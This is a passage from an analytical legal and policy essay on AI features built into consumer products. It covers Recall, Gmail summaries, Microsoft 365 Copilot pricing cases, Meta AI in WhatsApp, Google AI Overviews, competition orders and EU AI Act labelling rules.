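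The security problem and the consent problem were separate. Microsoft could have encrypted the database and still left Recall on by default, and people who opted in also needed the encryption. But making Recall opt-in limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. When the website Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024 with the sensitive-information filter on, Recall still saved a credit card number typed into a text document. Only people who had turned Recall on were exposed to that mistake.

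It is less clear whether European law would have required the change. If Microsoft never receives the screenshots, it can argue that it isn't processing personal data. But the cookie rule applied in Planet49 requires consent to store any information on a user's device, personal or not, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested, and nobody had requested that Recall be on by default. Microsoft could reply that the rule is aimed at outsiders who access a device, and that a program on a laptop may store its own files there. No court appears to have decided the point.

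### Agreeing to the processing without accepting the errors

Suppose a tenant in Munich turns on Gmail's smart features. The landlord's email announces a rent increase of €50 a month, but Gemini's summary says €500. The tenant has agreed to let Google process the email, and if that consent is valid, Google needs no other permission to produce the summary. But the GDPR imposes a separate duty of accuracy, whatever legal basis a company uses. The tenant's other claims would depend on contract or negligence.

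If Google had no right to process the email, a perfect summary would not make the processing lawful, and Thele's case would be no weaker if Gemini never made an error. Missing consent also does not show that an error was careless. Telling users they can turn the feature off therefore answers at most one of the two complaints, the one about consent or the one about errors.

The remedies differ too. Withdrawing consent stops future processing but doesn't correct a false summary that somebody has already acted on, and getting the summary corrected doesn't stop Google from processing the next email.

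In an American court, however, the wrong figure could help the tenant's privacy claim, because a false summary of a particular message is good evidence that Gemini processed it. The first Thele complaint lacked that kind of fact.

### People who only sent the email

The sender of an email can't control the recipient's settings. Someone who writes from a Yahoo address to tell a friend who uses Gmail about a divorce never sees Gmail's smart features and can't switch them off. This is true even when the friend deliberately turned them on.

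California's wiretapping law seems to help the sender because it requires the consent of all parties, so the friend's agreement would not be enough (Insurance Journal, 2025). But the class in the original Thele complaint included only people with Google accounts whose own smart features Google had turned on, which would have excluded the Yahoo user.

Earlier lawsuits did include such people. Google used to scan Gmail messages to choose advertisements, and it argued that anyone who wrote to a Gmail address had implicitly consented to the scanning. Judge Koh rejected that argument in 2013 because it would have allowed Google to intercept the messages for any purpose. But in 2014 she refused to let the case continue as a class action. Some people had known about the scanning and others hadn't, so the court would have had to examine consent person by person.

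A later case on behalf of people without Gmail accounts led to a proposed settlement under which Google would scan messages in the inbox instead of in transit, a change Fortune (2017) calls a technicality. Koh rejected the settlement, partly because it didn't adequately explain that Google would still scan emails in transit for security and later search them for advertising data. In June 2017, Google announced that it would stop using Gmail content to personalise advertisements.

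Senders today would have a better argument than Thele on one point. Wise told the plaintiffs to disable the feature, but a sender can't disable it and could avoid it only by never writing to Gmail users. Senders would have a harder time getting evidence, because the summary appears on the recipient's screen and the sender would usually learn of it only if the recipient mentioned it.

There is a reasonable case against giving senders a veto. People have long shown letters to friends or asked an assistant to summarise them, and few would say they need the writer's permission. Most senders presumably accept that spam filters process their messages. If every correspondent had to agree to every tool, one sender's refusal could stop a blind recipient from using software that reads email aloud.

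European law regulates what the company does with the message. The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal use of email, but it does apply to the company that provides the service. Google's notice relies on the consent of the account holder, who can't consent on the sender's behalf, so Google presumably has to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing the sender's information. A summary that only the recipient sees would probably pass that test more easily than using the message to improve a product. The ePrivacy Directive may be stricter because it refers to the consent of "the users concerned", but lawyers disagree about whether this means both sender and recipient, and whether the directive still applies after delivery. Workplace email is also subject to the employer's rules, which Microsoft's Copilot bypassed when a bug let it summarise messages labelled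 confidential.

Senders also have an interest in accuracy that doesn't depend on consent. The landlord who asked for €50 now has a tenant who thinks the request was for €500. As happened to the BBC, software replaced the landlord's correct statement with a false one under the landlord's name.

Recall creates the same problem for chat messages, and making Recall opt-in didn't solve it. Two people may set their messages to disappear after an hour, but if one of them uses Recall, it can keep a picture of the conversation for months. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default, using a function designed to stop people copying films. Signal said Microsoft had given app makers no better way to stop Recall from capturing their apps. The block can interfere with screen readers for blind people, so users can switch it off after a warning.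 The other person in the conversation can't tell whether they have.

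## Copilot in Microsoft 365: higher prices and disclaimed errors

Microsoft made Recall opt-in before releasing it to the public. But it added Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and other Office programs, to existing home subscriptions and charged subscribers more when they next renewed.

### The plan behind the cancel button

The change reached Australia on 31 October 2024 and the rest of the world in January 2025. In Australia, the annual price of Microsoft 365 rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Subscribers with automatic renewal would pay the new price unless they cancelled.

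Subscribers could also have kept the same programs, without Copilot, at the old price on the Classic plan. To find it, they had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page, which someone who wanted to keep using Word had no obvious reason to do.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary on 27 October 2025, seeking penalties, and compensation for subscribers. Its case rests on a blog post and two emails. Microsoft sent the first email to about 2.7 million subscribers at least 30 days before their renewal date. In it, Microsoft announced the higher price and listed "AI-powered features" among the things they would keep by continuing. A week before renewal, Microsoft emailed them again to repeat that they would pay more unless they cancelled. Neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned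 Classic.

In its *Concise Statement* (2025), the ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled subscribers into believing they had to accept Copilot and pay more, or else cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic because it knew many consumers were sceptical of Copilot. The ACCC doesn't need to prove that motive to win, since conduct can be misleading under Australian consumer law without intent to mislead.

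The ACCC doesn't argue that Microsoft needed permission to add Copilot or to raise its prices. Microsoft would probably have avoided the lawsuit by adding one sentence about the Classic plan to its emails, even if it had still moved everyone who did nothing to the more expensive plan.

The ACCC measures each subscriber's loss as the price difference between the two plans, which is A$40 or A$50 a year on annual billing and A$48 or A$60 on monthly billing. If all 2.7 million subscribers had preferred Classic, they would have overpaid by A$108 million to A$162 million a year. The real figure must be lower, because some wanted Copilot and others would have ignored the choice. For each breach, the court can impose a penalty of A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's adjusted turnover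 for the period instead.

### An apology and a defence

Ten days after the lawsuit began, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers. It said it "could have been clearer" about Classic, the plan without AI, and offered to refund the price difference to people who switched to it by 31 December 2025. Subscribers who kept Copilot got no refund, and the offer didn't cover those who had already cancelled.

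Microsoft is still fighting the case. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, the company accepts that it raised the prices, sent the emails and left Classic out of them, but disputes that it had to mention Classic.

Microsoft's best argument is that Classic was a "retention offer". Phone companies often offer a discount to customers about to leave, and nobody expects them to advertise it to everyone else. Microsoft adds that Classic was a lesser product that would get no new AI features and eventually disappear. But a retention discount is normally a special deal, whereas Classic let people keep what they already had at the price they already paid. Subscribers emailed about changes to their plan could reasonably expect to be told that they could avoid those changes.

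Microsoft also relies on a blog post and a support article from January 2025, which did mention Classic. These would have helped subscribers who looked for them. Maddocks doubts that they cancel out the message in the renewal emails, and expects Microsoft to struggle in court.

Microsoft denies that Copilot is a separate product. It calls Copilot "an umbrella brand" for AI features and says that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model". On this view, subscribers ask for Copilot by using a product that includes it, just as searchers ask for an AI Overview by using Google. The argument is harder to make for Microsoft than for Google, because Microsoft was selling the same programs without Copilot for A$50 less. Even if improvements are part of any subscription, the argument also doesn't explain why Microsoft's emails left out the way to decline this one.

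No judgment in the ACCC's case appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Federal Court dismissed another claim over Microsoft emails under the same law, but it was unrelated to Copilot. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* that Peters v Microsoft concerned one man's correspondence with a Microsoft relationship manager and customer support about a "browser-security concept" he had identified. The court held that he had no reasonable prospect of proving that the messages were misleading. It didn't consider the renewal emails, so the decision doesn't indicate whether the ACCC will win.

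### The Italian and British investigations

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened its own investigation on 26 June. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers information in fragments and didn't make clear enough that the subscription now included AI. It also objects that Microsoft seems to have placed people on the more expensive plan "by default" unless they withdrew. The authority is considering whether Microsoft's communication was an aggressive practice, one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. Of the three cases, Italy's comes closest to treating the default itself as part of the wrongdoing. Microsoft said it would cooperate, according to *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* (Calatayud, 2026).

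Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July. Microsoft had given British subscribers Copilot at no extra cost for the rest of their subscription period, then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the annual price of a Personal plan as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without. The free months worked much like a trial that nobody had signed up for, though they let people find out whether they wanted Copilot before paying for it, provided they knew they could refuse.

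The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), stresses that the CMA has made no finding. It is gathering evidence until December and has promised an update by the end of the year. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was reviewing the CMA's claims and would work with the regulator, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (2026). The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The law firm Slaughter and May says the investigation relies on existing law about unfair commercial practices, and that separate British rules on subscriptions should take effect in spring 2027.

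Like Thele's claim against Google, these cases would be no weaker if the AI never made a mistake.

### The confidential emails

Copilot's best-documented fault affected workplaces. Employers can label emails, for example as "Confidential", and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway. Windows Central notes that Microsoft had begun adding this chat tool to Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs for people with a Microsoft 365 licence.

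Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that a fix followed in February. Microsoft later said it had deployed the fix worldwide for enterprise customers. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* suggests that press coverage may have sped up the deployment.

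The fault lasted at least 13 days before Microsoft issued the advisory, and probably longer. TechInformed found that the public copies of the incident notices omit when the defect began, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. The user had written the emails, so a worker usually got a summary of their own message. If that is right, the fault was less serious than some headlines implied. But an employer may use the label to control what software does with a message as well as who reads it. A law firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from its files could have broken that promise without knowing. A sent reply also often contains earlier messages from the other person, who had no say over the label or Copilot.

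Copilot's error was reading email it should never have read, not hallucinating, and its summaries may all have been accurate. A notice telling people to check Copilot's answers would not have helped, because checking a summary against the email doesn't reveal that Copilot wasn't supposed to read it. The employers had done what a careful customer is supposed to do by setting the policy, but Microsoft's software failed to apply it.

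### What the contracts say about mistakes

In spring 2026, news sites noticed that Microsoft's terms for its consumer chatbot included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." In the same terms, dated October 2025, Microsoft also told people not to rely on Copilot for important advice and to use it at their own risk. Microsoft called the wording a leftover from an earlier version of the product and said it would change it.

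The sentence embarrassed Microsoft, which sells Copilot as a help with work, but it has less to do with paid subscriptions than the coverage suggested. Those terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot apps unless Microsoft states in the app that they apply. The main contract for a Personal or Family subscriber is the Microsoft Services Agreement. Most businesses that buy online or through a reseller sign the Microsoft Customer Agreement, although large ones can negotiate. The table compares the standard versions of both agreements, using the September 2025 text of the Services Agreement.

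| | Home subscriber | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that answers are correct | None; Microsoft provides the service "as is" | None; the main promise for online services is about availability |
| Advice on reliance | AI is no substitute for professional advice | The customer decides how to use the output |
| Most that Microsoft will pay | One month's fee, or US$10 if the service is free | What the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months |
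| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded |
| Someone sues over copyright in the output | The user deals with it | Microsoft defends the customer, on conditions |

An Australian who pays A$16 a month for Microsoft 365 Personal could therefore recover A$16 under the contract, however large the loss.

The last row shows that Microsoft accepts some of the risk of what Copilot writes. Since 2023 it has promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over the output, provided they leave its safety filters on and don't intentionally infringe. It makes no similar promise about false output. One likely reason is that Microsoft can influence the copyright risk through its filters and choice of model, and the same lawsuit could threaten many customers, while the damage from a wrong figure depends more on what the customer does with it. But Microsoft also has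 more control than any customer over how often Copilot gets figures wrong, so this explains only part of the difference.

The business agreement would also have capped claims over the confidential emails. It lifts the cap when either side breaches confidentiality, but keeps it for customer data, which includes the customer's email.

### Who pays for a wrong answer at work

Suppose an accounting firm pays A$10,000 a year for Copilot. An employee asks it to summarise a contract, the summary gives the wrong deadline, and a client who relies on it loses A$60,000. The client has no contract with Microsoft, so it claims against the firm, which is generally responsible for its employees' work. The firm could recover at most A$10,000 from Microsoft, and probably nothing, because Microsoft never promised that the summary would be right. The firm or its insurer would therefore pay at least A$50,000.

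The employee rarely has to repay the money, because employment law in many countries makes it hard to recover losses from staff who were merely careless. But the employer can still blame the employee. NHS Digital, part of England's health service, tells staff in its guidance that "it is your responsibility to check the accuracy of Copilot outputs", if possible against an independent second source. It also bans them from using Copilot for clinical decisions.

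The guidance is sensible because the person using the summary is often the only one who can compare it with the original. But using it to assign blame is less fair when the employer chose the tool and expects people to work faster with it. A worker who checks every line loses much of the time the tool saves. The Munich court raised the same objection about AI Overviews.

An error from Microsoft Copilot ended up in a British police report. Before a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police supplied intelligence that supported a ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Its report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search, then corrected himself in January 2026 and said it came from Copilot. He retired within days. Inspectors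 had found several inaccuracies in the report besides the Copilot error.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft paid anything. The company said that Copilot links to its sources and encourages people to review them. That is a fair reply to the police, who should have checked whether the match existed, but not to the fans, who had no chance to check and hadn't agreed to any terms.

### Where consumer law overrides the terms

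Under Microsoft's consumer agreement, customers keep the rights that local law protects. In Australia, goods, including software, must be of acceptable quality, and businesses must provide services with due care and skill. A contract term that tries to exclude these guarantees has no effect. In ACCC v Valve (2016), the Federal Court treated downloaded computer games as goods and held that Valve, which runs the online shop Steam, had misled Australians by telling them they had no right to refunds. Since Copilot runs largely on Microsoft's servers, a court might class it as a service instead, and a subscriber would then have to show a lack of care.

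British consumers have similar rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Digital content they pay for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and the seller can't contract out of this.

These laws don't require every answer to be correct. A court would have to decide what a reasonable buyer expects of an AI assistant, and no court seems to have done so for Copilot. A single wrong date would probably not be enough for a subscriber to win. If Copilot regularly changed the figures in people's documents while Microsoft advertised it for household budgets, the subscriber's case would be much stronger.

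Employers get less legal protection. Australian law treats many businesses as consumers for purchases of up to A$100,000, which would include the accounting firm's subscription. But for products that people don't ordinarily buy for personal use, the seller may limit its liability to providing the service again or paying for a replacement, if that is fair and reasonable. A corrected summary would not help a client who has already missed the deadline. In Britain, a business can ask a court to strike down an unreasonable term in a supplier's standard contract, while American courts usually uphold such terms between businesses.

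### Whether charging weakens a disclaimer

Charging for a feature makes it harder to disclaim, though less so than a subscriber might hope. Courts should consider price, among other things, under both the Australian test of acceptable quality and the British test of satisfactory quality. The British rights to decent digital content mostly apply only if the consumer has paid for it or for something it came with. And a company that raises a subscription price by 45% because of what its email called "powerful AI features" can't convincingly say afterwards that those features were for entertainment.

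Microsoft can reply that people pay for a tool, not for correct answers. Nobody expects a refund from the maker of a spellchecker that missed a typo in a job application. Full compensation could also cost more than the feature earns. Suppose one subscriber in 200 lost A$10,000 each year by relying on Copilot. Covering those losses would cost A$50 per subscriber, the entire price increase for the Personal plan. The loss figures are invented, but they show why a seller of cheap software would want to limit what it pays.

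That argument supports a limit, though not necessarily one as low as a month's fee. It is much stronger for wrong answers than for the confidential emails. Customers know that Microsoft can't make a language model that is always right, but businesses paid for a product that was supposed to follow confidentiality labels, and Microsoft is able to make software that does so.

Bundling complicates the argument because subscribers who never wanted Copilot have the strongest complaint about the price but are the least likely to use it and be misled by its mistakes.

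## What regulators have required of built-in AI

Consumer authorities are investigating what Microsoft told subscribers about Copilot and its price. Competition authorities ask whether a company is using one popular product to win the market for another. Their cases over AI in WhatsApp and Google Search have produced some specific orders, but these protect rival AI companies and publishers more directly than the people who read the AI's answers.

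### Meta AI and the missing request

In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. A coloured circle appeared on the main screen, and the search bar displayed the prompt "Ask Meta AI". In July the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation and sent officials to inspect Meta's Italian offices. It objected, more directly than most regulators have, that Meta had combined the two services "without any prior request from users".

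The Italian Competition Authority (2025) suspected Meta of tying, which means making people who want one product take a second one with it. Tying can break EU competition law if the company dominates the market for the first product. In its opening decision, the authority cited a report that about 90% of Italians use WhatsApp every month. Messenger, which Meta also owns, was the next most popular messaging app, with 47.7%.

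The authority then had to show that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products. It reasoned that people use WhatsApp to talk to each other and Meta AI to get answers, that the two run on different technology, and that Meta also offers the assistant on its own website. Users could not remove the circle or the search prompt. They could add ChatGPT as a contact, but Meta's assistant stayed on the screen.

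In 2007 an EU court upheld the European Commission's decision against Microsoft for including a media player in Windows, even though users could ignore the player and install another. Meta could argue that nobody has to tap the Meta AI circle, but Microsoft tried a similar argument unsuccessfully. The Italian competition authority relied on the Microsoft case.

The authority treated the fact that users had not asked for Meta AI as part of the evidence that Meta was "imposing" a second product. But it was concerned about harm to competitors, so a false answer from the assistant would not have strengthened the case. Millions of WhatsApp users had become potential users of Meta AI almost overnight. Because the assistant can remember what people tell it, its answers might become more useful to them over time and make them less likely to try a competing assistant.

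### How the case turned to rival chatbots

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect their own software to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026 the new terms would shut out other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT. The Italian authority widened its investigation in November, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025). It did not order Meta to remove the circle or to let users switch it off.

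The European Commission had opened its own case on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

On 9 June the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before October 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has used this emergency power only once before under its current rules. According to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's conduct breaks competition law "at first sight", so the final decision could still go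 the other way.

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp to reach customers and that their chatbots strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a summary of the full decision released in October.

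Italy closed its case in June 2026 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law. Armellini's *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (2026) reports that it did so because the Commission had extended its investigation of the same issue to Italy. MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) adds that the Italian authority lost its jurisdiction as a result.

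The Italian and Commission investigations only partly overlap. The Italian one began with Meta putting its assistant in front of people who hadn't asked for it, while the Commission's announcements are about rivals' access and don't mention pre-installation. Ribera said the order preserved people's choice of assistants "without that decision being made for them", but people who want no assistant still have the circle for Meta's on their screen. The Commission says it is still investigating all parts of the case, so it might yet take up the original Italian complaint.

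### The wrong phone number

The best-known mistake by Meta AI in WhatsApp came in June 2025, a month before the Italian investigation began. The Guardian reported that a man waiting for a train in northern England had asked the assistant for the train company's helpline, and it gave him the mobile number of a stranger in Oxfordshire. When the passenger challenged it, the assistant gave contradictory explanations of where the number had come from.

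Meta said it doesn't train the assistant on the phone numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations. It pointed out that the stranger's number was already on a public website and had the same first five digits as the train company's number. The model may have memorised the number from the web, or it may have produced the first five digits correctly and generated the rest at random. A made-up number can easily belong to somebody because so many possible numbers are in use.

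Meta had added the assistant to the app without being asked, but the passenger chose to consult it, so the case is closer to Walters v. OpenAI than to one involving an AI Overview. It made no difference to the stranger, or to MacIsaac, whether anyone had asked for the feature.

The Commission's order would not have protected him either, because a rival chatbot in WhatsApp could make the same mistake. A more useful precaution would be for the assistant to give a company's phone number only if it appears on that company's own website. A competition authority has little reason to demand this, and data protection law is a more natural basis because it imposes a duty of accuracy.

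WhatsApp also lets a member of a group chat ask Meta AI a question, and everyone in the group sees the answer, including those who didn't request it. Since April 2025 WhatsApp has offered a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy that stops people from using a chat's messages for AI features, so a group can keep the assistant out of its conversation even though nobody can remove it from the app.

### A British right for publishers to refuse

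Google's AI Overviews raise a similar problem for publishers. For two years, publishers had no good way to keep their articles out of the overviews while still appearing in ordinary search results. They could block Google from showing any text from a page, but that also removed the description under the page's link in ordinary results.

Britain has gone furthest in changing this. In October 2025 the CMA, its competition authority, gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for a company with substantial and entrenched market power. This status lets the CMA write specific rules for Google without first proving that it broke the law. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed a rule on the use of publishers' work.

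The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over how generative AI uses the content Google collects for search, and to explain clearly what it does with that content. The rule covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's AI services outside search. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* also requires Google to present options and default settings in a way that lets publishers make informed decisions in their own interests. The CMA has not imposed a comparable requirement on the settings that searchers see.

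The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a "publisher", so the term covers a law firm or a solar company as well as a newspaper. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google said it could let publishers withdraw individual pages but needed nine months to build the controls. In March 2026, before the rule took effect, Google announced that it was developing a way to opt out of AI features in Search. The CMA took this as a sign that complying would not be very burdensome.

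The right to refuse protects a publisher's reputation better than its income. A newspaper that opts out no longer risks being cited in a garbled overview, but Google can still answer the question from other websites, and the searcher may still not click on anything. Google loses more from a refusal if the newspaper has an exclusive story, or if many publishers refuse together. The rule helps a business like Wolf River even less, because an overview could still draw on other people's pages about the business if it opted out its own website.

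The European Commission opened a case on the same subject on 9 December 2025. It is investigating whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Google Search. It is also looking at how Google uses YouTube videos to train its models. The Commission does not appear to have reached a final decision as of early December 2026.

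### Why Chegg and Penske lost

The American publishers Chegg, which sells study help online, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google in 2025. They said AI Overviews had reduced their traffic and revenue, and that they could not keep their work out of the overviews without disappearing from search results.

One of their main theories was "reciprocal dealing", in which a powerful company makes its customers provide something in return for its services. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that, under this theory, Google compelled publishers to supply material for AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in search results.

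On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The publishers had alleged only that they expected Google to send them visitors if they made their pages freely available. "But an expectation is not an agreement," Mehta wrote (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). In his view, the expectation merely described how a search engine works.

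The publishers reasonably answer that a company that can make a website almost invisible doesn't need a signed agreement to get what it wants. But their theory was about an exchange, and Google never promised them any visitors. Mehta wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers and suggested that the problem might be one for Congress or regulators. British publishers got a right that American publishers could not win in court, largely because the CMA did not have to find that an agreement existed.

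In March 2026 Mehta had dismissed a similar suit by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. They argued that Google tied its AI answers to its search engine, but conceded that they had described the tied product badly. He held that they lacked standing to bring the claims about search, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*.

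These rulings bear on former Google employee Tracy Pizzo's theory about why schools can't turn the overviews off. A tying claim requires two separate products, but separateness matters much less to the reasoning about expectations and agreements, which would be the same if every school could turn the overviews off. Pizzo may still be right about Google's motive, since the company has other tying claims to worry about.

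### What searchers can switch off

None of this lets searchers turn off AI Overviews. They still have only the "Web" filter, though they can avoid AI Mode by not opening it.

The CMA's rule affects what searchers read, because a publisher that opts out removes its pages from the AI overviews they see. The publisher has no duty to consider whether the remaining pages are any good.

### Labels under the EU's AI Act

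The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting readers. Article 50, its main transparency rule, has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains three duties that matter for built-in AI.

A company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Meta AI probably meets this requirement easily, because "AI" is in its name. It is less clear whether someone who types a search into Google is interacting directly with Gemini, but Google labels its AI overviews anyway.

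A company whose system generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Readers don't see this mark. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to give companies until 2 December to comply for systems that were already on the market in August. Tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the user's input are exempt. An accurate summary might qualify, but "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" changed the meaning of the BBC's alert. Since a company can't know in advance which summaries will be wrong, it would be safer to mark them all.

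The remaining duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI to produce the text must disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Google could hardly use that exception for AI Overviews, because nobody reviews them before they appear. It could argue that text generated for one searcher has not been "published" within the meaning of the Act.

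A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 50 does not require the text to be true, so the overview that accused the Munich publishers of running a scam would have complied if Google had labelled and marked it correctly.

### The case for building AI in

Meta told Reuters that the assistant gave Italians the chance to use AI "in a place they already know, trust and understand", Verdict reports. Google spokesperson José Castañeda said people find Search more helpful with AI Overviews and use it more.

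This argument has some merit, because many people would never compare chatbots or install one, and some of them will benefit from an assistant that is already there. An opt-in feature mostly reaches people who are confident with technology. Google's claim is harder to accept as it stands, because Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews from some people and found that they were just as satisfied with their search results. Increased use is also weak evidence of benefit when people can't turn the feature off.

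Companies also argue that asking permission for every feature would wear people out. People often click away cookie banners without reading them, for example. The European Commission accepted a version of this argument in November 2025, when it proposed letting people set their cookie preferences once instead of on every website.

How much attention people pay depends on the message, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a website's encryption, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. This suggests that people haven't stopped reading warnings altogether. But the two kinds looked different and appeared in different circumstances, so the study doesn't show that one good question about AI would get careful answers.

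It is fair to object that a pop-up before every summary would tire users. That objection is weaker against asking once, when a feature first arrives, and it doesn't apply to an off switch in the settings, because people who like the feature never have to look at the switch.

### What each tool does about errors

The table compares an off switch, a label, a publisher's right to refuse and a ban on tying, assuming the company leaves the model itself unchanged.

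| Tool | Number of errors | Who sees them | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Same error rate, but fewer answers and so fewer errors | Only people who leave the feature on | None |
| Label | No direct effect | The same people, though some may believe less of what they read | None |
| Publisher's right to refuse | Could rise or fall, depending on who refuses | The same people | None for readers; publishers may be able to negotiate payment |
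| Ban on tying | Depends on which assistant people use instead | Fewer people who use the assistant only because it was there | Possible for excluded rivals, but not for misled readers |

Suppose Google shows a million overviews and 9% of them, or 90,000, are wrong. If people who account for a tenth of those searches switch the feature off, the number falls to 81,000. That spares some readers, but everyone who keeps the feature faces the same 9% risk. Switching it off does even less for the people the overviews describe, since Ashley MacIsaac would still have lost his booking if one concert organiser had left overviews on.

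A label instead changes how much readers believe. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". So a label may protect some readers from errors but also make them doubt correct answers. It can also help the company argue in court that readers knew they were looking at AI output.

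The effect of a publisher's refusal on accuracy is hard to predict. If medical charities opt out and forums don't, overviews about liver tests will probably get worse, but the famous overview about glue on pizza would have been better without the joking thread. Reliable publishers seem more likely to refuse, since they have more to lose when a summary replaces a visit, but nobody appears to have measured this.

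A ban on tying might not change much even for competition. After the Windows case, Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the media player, but it charged the same price for both versions and almost nobody bought the one without the player. WhatsApp users might behave differently if they could remove Meta AI for free, because some of them want it gone. Those who replaced it with another chatbot would be exposed to that chatbot's mistakes instead.

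Of the four tools, only a ban on tying could lead directly to a claim for damages. EU law lets anyone who suffers loss from a breach of competition law sue for compensation. If the Commission issues a final decision that Meta broke the rules, a chatbot company that Meta shut out of WhatsApp could claim its lost profits. The man whose phone number Meta AI gave to a stranger could not use that decision, because his trouble came from a wrong answer rather than a breach of competition law.
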